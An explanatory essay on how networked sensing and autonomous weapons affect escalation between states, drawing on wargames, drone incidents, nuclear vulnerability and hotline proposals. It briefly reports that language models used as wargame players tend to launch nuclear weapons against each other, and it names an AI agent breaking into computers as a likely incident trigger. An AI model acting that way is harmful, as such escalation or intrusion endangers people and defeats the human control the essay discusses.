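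No treaty deals specifically with abandoned sensors. Protocol V of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires states to mark and clear unexploded and abandoned munitions, but it does not cover cameras or data recorders, which contain no explosives. In 2022 the German security researcher Matthias Marx bought a used US military device for scanning fingerprints and eyes on eBay for $68. It had last been used near Kandahar in 2012. Its memory card still held the names, photographs and biometric data of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq, The New York Times reported. Some were wanted men, while others had worked with the Americans or had simply been stopped at a checkpoint.

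## How networked sensing affects escalation between states

A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or draws in more countries. Networked sensors and uncrewed machines can affect escalation even between states at peace, because these states constantly watch one another and their ships and aircraft meet at sea and along borders. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people play out an invented crisis, and from a few real incidents.

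### When machines react faster than people can check

Suppose state A's warning network classifies a flock of birds as incoming drones. If an officer needs three minutes to spot the error and the counterattack takes ten minutes to launch, the officer can stop it. If A has cut the launch time to one minute, its missiles are in the air before the officer spots the error. State B's sensors then detect a real attack, so B's officers will find no error however carefully they check the data.

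Fear of such an attack may also lead a government to strike first. Burgess Laird argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state facing weapons that act at machine speed may expect to lose much of its force at the start. He adds that machines may misinterpret restraint. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, software written to exploit every opening may respond by advancing.

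*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by the American research institute RAND. It was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

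To signal resolve, the players also changed how autonomously their systems operated. This is worrying because the setting that makes a government look determined also removes the person who could correct a false detection.

RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game can't show whether the same players would have escalated as far with slower weapons. People also decide how the machines in a tabletop game behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions.

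CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later experiment that had a comparison group. In early 2023, CSIS gave 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security the same crisis to manage. They played Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with the nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave only one group an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities. Both groups faced the same moves from Purple State, which became more aggressive in each of three rounds.

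In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military options alone. The group without an estimate put more effort into diplomatic contact to find out what Purple State's AI could do. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory.

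The experiment doesn't contradict RAND's result, however. With about 15 people in each group, it could reliably detect only very large differences, such as half of one group choosing an option compared with more than 90% of the other. The players also made every decision themselves, at human speed, so the experiment tested how people react to what they know about a rival's AI, not how two automated systems react to each other.

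Some newer wargames replace human players with language models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, subtitled "We Don't Know", League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed rivals with a border dispute. According to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, language models tend to use nuclear weapons against each other in abstract scenarios, but this is of limited value for understanding real crises.

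Faster sensing can also make a crisis safer. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and a network identifies it in one minute instead of four, leaders have nine minutes to decide instead of six. The danger comes from using the saved time to counterattack sooner.

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether a warning of incoming American nuclear missiles was real. He correctly reported it as a malfunction. An essay in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that automation bias could lead a future officer in his position to accept the machine's error. But it also suggests that governments may not automate such decisions, because leaders want to keep control over nuclear escalation and armies want systems that work.

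### Losing a machine instead of a crew

A government may react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a pilot. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with pairs of wargames that differed in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew, a method described in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did.

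That result is unusually clear, but officers around a table don't face angry voters or a rival who might shoot down another drone the next day. Real incidents give some idea of whether the pattern holds.

In December 2016 a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater glider, a small uncrewed device that measures the temperature and saltiness of seawater, in the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China returned it five days later. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed US surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing. That crisis was much more serious, although it didn't lead to fighting either. The two incidents are only a rough guide to how much the presence of a crew matters, because a seizure and a fatal collision also differ in other ways.

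Iran's shooting down of a US Navy Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 came much closer to starting a war. The Global Hawk is a large surveillance drone that costs more than $100 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump's explanation supports this. He said he had called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due because killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said that Iran had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American plane flying nearby.

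Both governments thus seem to have treated an uncrewed aircraft differently from a crewed one. But the United States had prepared a retaliatory strike, whereas none of Lin-Greenberg's teams proposed one after losing a drone. Losing an expensive drone in an already tense confrontation can evidently bring a government close to using force.

### Drones and missiles over NATO countries

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. NATO jets shot some of them down, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, but NATO did not strike back at Russia. More incidents followed, including these in November 2026:

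| Date | What entered | What NATO forces did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | A drone from Belarus, into Lithuania | Held fire over a built-up area, then failed twice to shoot it down |
| 20 November | Three Russian cruise missiles, into Poland | Cleared a pilot to fire, but he couldn't confirm the target |
| 24 November | A Russian reconnaissance drone, into Poland | Authorised shooting it down, then held fire |
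| 27 November | A drone of unknown origin, into Latvia | Scrambled jets and launched an interceptor drone |

Detecting a drone didn't always reveal whose it was. A military official quoted in Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) thought the first drone might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that the drone over Latvia also appeared on a night when Ukraine was attacking Russia's Leningrad region. If a government had retaliated against Russia at once in either case, it might have been punishing Russia for a Ukrainian drone.

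NATO also had practical reasons for restraint. On 20 November, bad weather kept the pilot from identifying the target (The Vanguard USA, *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland*, 2026). Four days later, Poland's command cited the risk to civilians, and the drone had already turned east (Ion, *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO*, 2026).

An uncrewed aircraft can kill people on the ground, and so can a missile fired at it. Part of the missile that missed over Lithuania came down in the Biržai district. If an incident like this killed several villagers, it would no longer be just the loss of a machine. Wong recalled that the first human deaths in RAND's wargame "really raised the temperature".

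### Do lower stakes invite provocation?

Lin-Greenberg thinks drones create a moral hazard. In his talk, he said leaders are more willing to start a confrontation when they don't have to risk a crew. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to grow. Using or shooting down drones creates "new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Space Daily quotes him, so a government can do more than protest without killing anyone.

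More frequent drone flights can cancel the benefit of a lower risk per flight. If a drone flight is a fifth as likely as a crewed flight to cause a serious crisis, but a government sends drones ten times as often, the total risk doubles. Nobody has measured these two numbers well enough to tell which effect is larger.

The incidents in Poland don't prove intent either. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the three missiles a provocation, and his defence minister suspected a link to a military exercise of European troops about 22 miles from where one missile fell. But Russia fires so much at Ukraine that some of it would go astray by accident. If jamming or faults had sent 0.2% of the 4,442 long-range drones it launched in January 2026 across a NATO border, about nine would have crossed that month. A rise in the share that cross the border would therefore be better evidence of intent than a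 rise in the number, though neither would be proof.

The situation has also changed despite restraint. According to Ion, a Polish deputy defence minister announced that NATO would send a radar surveillance aircraft to Poland, and Warsaw asked for more F-35 fighters. These steps are defensive, but they bring more crewed aircraft close to the drones and missiles, creating new opportunities for accidents.

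### Sensors that calm fears and sensors that find nuclear weapons

If two neighbours can each see that the other's tanks are still in their barracks, neither has to mobilise out of fear. In 1976 the United States set up ground sensors at two mountain passes in the Sinai desert, with the consent of Egypt and Israel. American civilians monitored the sensors to give warning if either army moved through the passes. The arrangement worked, but both governments also wanted to avoid another war, so it is hard to tell how much the sensors contributed.

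Good sensors are less reassuring to a state that depends on hiding its nuclear weapons. Many nuclear powers put some of their missiles on trucks or submarines to preserve a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a government believes an enemy can find these missiles, it may feel pressure in a crisis to use them before it loses them.

Analysts disagree about whether better sensing endangers missile trucks and submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that advances in remote sensing were eroding concealment, while more accurate weapons made whatever an attacker found easier to destroy. The Texas National Security Review essay describes how drones could watch missile trucks for long periods while software combined their pictures with other data almost in real time. At sea, sensors placed in narrow passages, such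 as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines.

Jonathan Gates, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2016, doubted that autonomous drones would make Britain's missile submarines vulnerable. The main reason for such doubts is the size of the ocean. If each sensor could detect a quiet submarine from 5 kilometres away, a line of 100 could monitor a passage 1,000 kilometres wide, but covering a million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 13,000. A submarine that crosses the line at 10 kilometres an hour can be 240 kilometres away a day later, where the sensors in the line can't locate it.

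Missile trucks are easier to see, but they can move. If a picture is 15 minutes old and the attacker's missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres from where the camera saw it. The attacker would have to track the truck until the missile arrives. The truck's owner can make tracking harder with tunnels and decoys.

An attacker would also have to destroy almost every missile. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missiles and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%, and on average five survive. If the country had only ten missiles, the chance of destroying them all would be 35%. If better sensing raised the chance of destroying each missile to 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 would rise to 61%.

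Lieber and Press are therefore more convincing about small arsenals and missiles on land, and Gates about submarines in the open ocean. However, fear of a first strike can be dangerous even when a strike isn't feasible, because an attacker would want to be nearly certain of success, whereas a government with ten missiles could be alarmed by a much smaller chance of losing them all. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), which summarises an earlier RAND study, warns that more sensor data and faster analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces are increasingly vulnerable, even without an attack.

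According to the Texas National Security Review essay, the less confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Better sensors on one side could therefore lead the other to automate more, leaving its officers less time to catch a false warning.

### Attacks on shared radars and satellites

In a conventional war, an army has good reason to attack the enemy's radars, satellites and command posts. But some of these also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, a problem known as entanglement. The enemy may then see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

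Laird illustrates this with a scenario set in about 2030. Russia has invaded Baltic territory, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. NATO intends the strikes to help drive out the invasion force, but Moscow could see them as the start of an attempt to disable networks on which Russia's nuclear arsenal relies. Russia's leaders might then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could. Laird draws on the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who argues that such fears can arise even if the attacker wants only to weaken the enemy's conventional forces.

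Cutting communications can be especially dangerous. According to most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would give local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. With such a system, destroying a conventional communication link could remove a safeguard against a false alarm. CSIS therefore warns that states need to learn how a rival's network is built before deciding which parts to attack.

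In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar near Armavir that gives warning of nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack on such a radar doesn't necessarily provoke a nuclear response. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. It might have interpreted the same attack by the United States very differently.

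Most sensors in an Internet of Battlefield Things, such as a microphone that listens for drones near a village, are too local to have a role in nuclear war. The risk of escalation comes from satellites and command networks, and plans such as CJADC2 increase it by connecting more of the armed forces to the same systems. Even an ordinary fault in these systems could cause alarm. When Starlink failed in July 2025, users could not immediately tell why. If it had failed during a confrontation between nuclear powers, some officers would probably have suspected an attack.

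A government could reduce the danger by giving its nuclear forces separate radars and radio links. This would cost a lot, and it would help only if rivals knew which systems to avoid and believed what they were told. The same information would also help an enemy plan a first strike.

### Hotlines

Governments have used hotlines for decades, with mixed results. Hotlines are of little use if one side doesn't want to talk. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day. A month earlier, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

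The United States and China announced a new channel after a summit in September 2026. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China referred to "AI incidents". An earlier proposal included telling the other side when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. That would address the problem of the flock of birds if the message arrived before the other side responded.

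According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained after the summit what counted as an incident or which agency would operate the channel. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. It is unclear whether the channel would also cover a collision between two naval drones.

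The United States and China were still developing their direct alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). No use of the channel is publicly known. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis, and the unanswered call of 2023 supports their argument.

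### Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems

The best precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had often manoeuvred dangerously close to one another, so the two navies agreed to use signals, keep their distance and meet regularly to discuss violations. States have no such agreement for autonomous systems yet, but the Texas National Security Review essay proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 one, in which they would share information about the systems they deploy.

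Existing rules for ships and aircraft are often ambiguous for uncrewed systems, or don't apply to them at all. CNAS and the Hoover Institution held a tabletop wargame on this problem, and the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them (Breaking Defense, 2024). This makes sense for preventing accidents, because if American drones always keep a kilometre away from crewed ships, there will be fewer collisions whatever Chinese drones do. But one side's rules can't stop the other from provoking an incident on purpose.

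Such rules would probably also have to cover deception. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that using increasingly autonomous vessels to deceive an opponent could be destabilising in the South China Sea. A captain who knows that some drones imitate warships has less reason to believe that a strange sensor reading is harmless.

States have agreed on some broader principles. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither commitment sets rules for how two drones should pass each other safely.

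### Deliberate delays

Stock markets have tried deliberate delays. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash that briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in trading when a share price moves too fast. Hostile states would find this harder to copy because no regulator can order both armies to stop, and a state that pauses alone has to accept that its enemy may continue.

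A delay doesn't have to apply to every response. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is a last defence against incoming missiles and would be useless if it had to wait several minutes. Firing back at the missile's launch site is usually less urgent. A navy could let the gun fire automatically but require a ten-minute wait and confirmation from a second type of sensor before any counterattack. The enemy's launcher might escape in that time, but a false detection would waste only some ammunition, unless the gun hit a civilian aircraft.

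No two states are known to have agreed on delays of this kind for conventional weapons, but individual forces sometimes wait. A NATO pilot over Poland held fire because he couldn't identify the target, and the missiles fell near three Polish villages and towns without hurting anyone. If one had hit a house, holding fire would have been much harder to defend.
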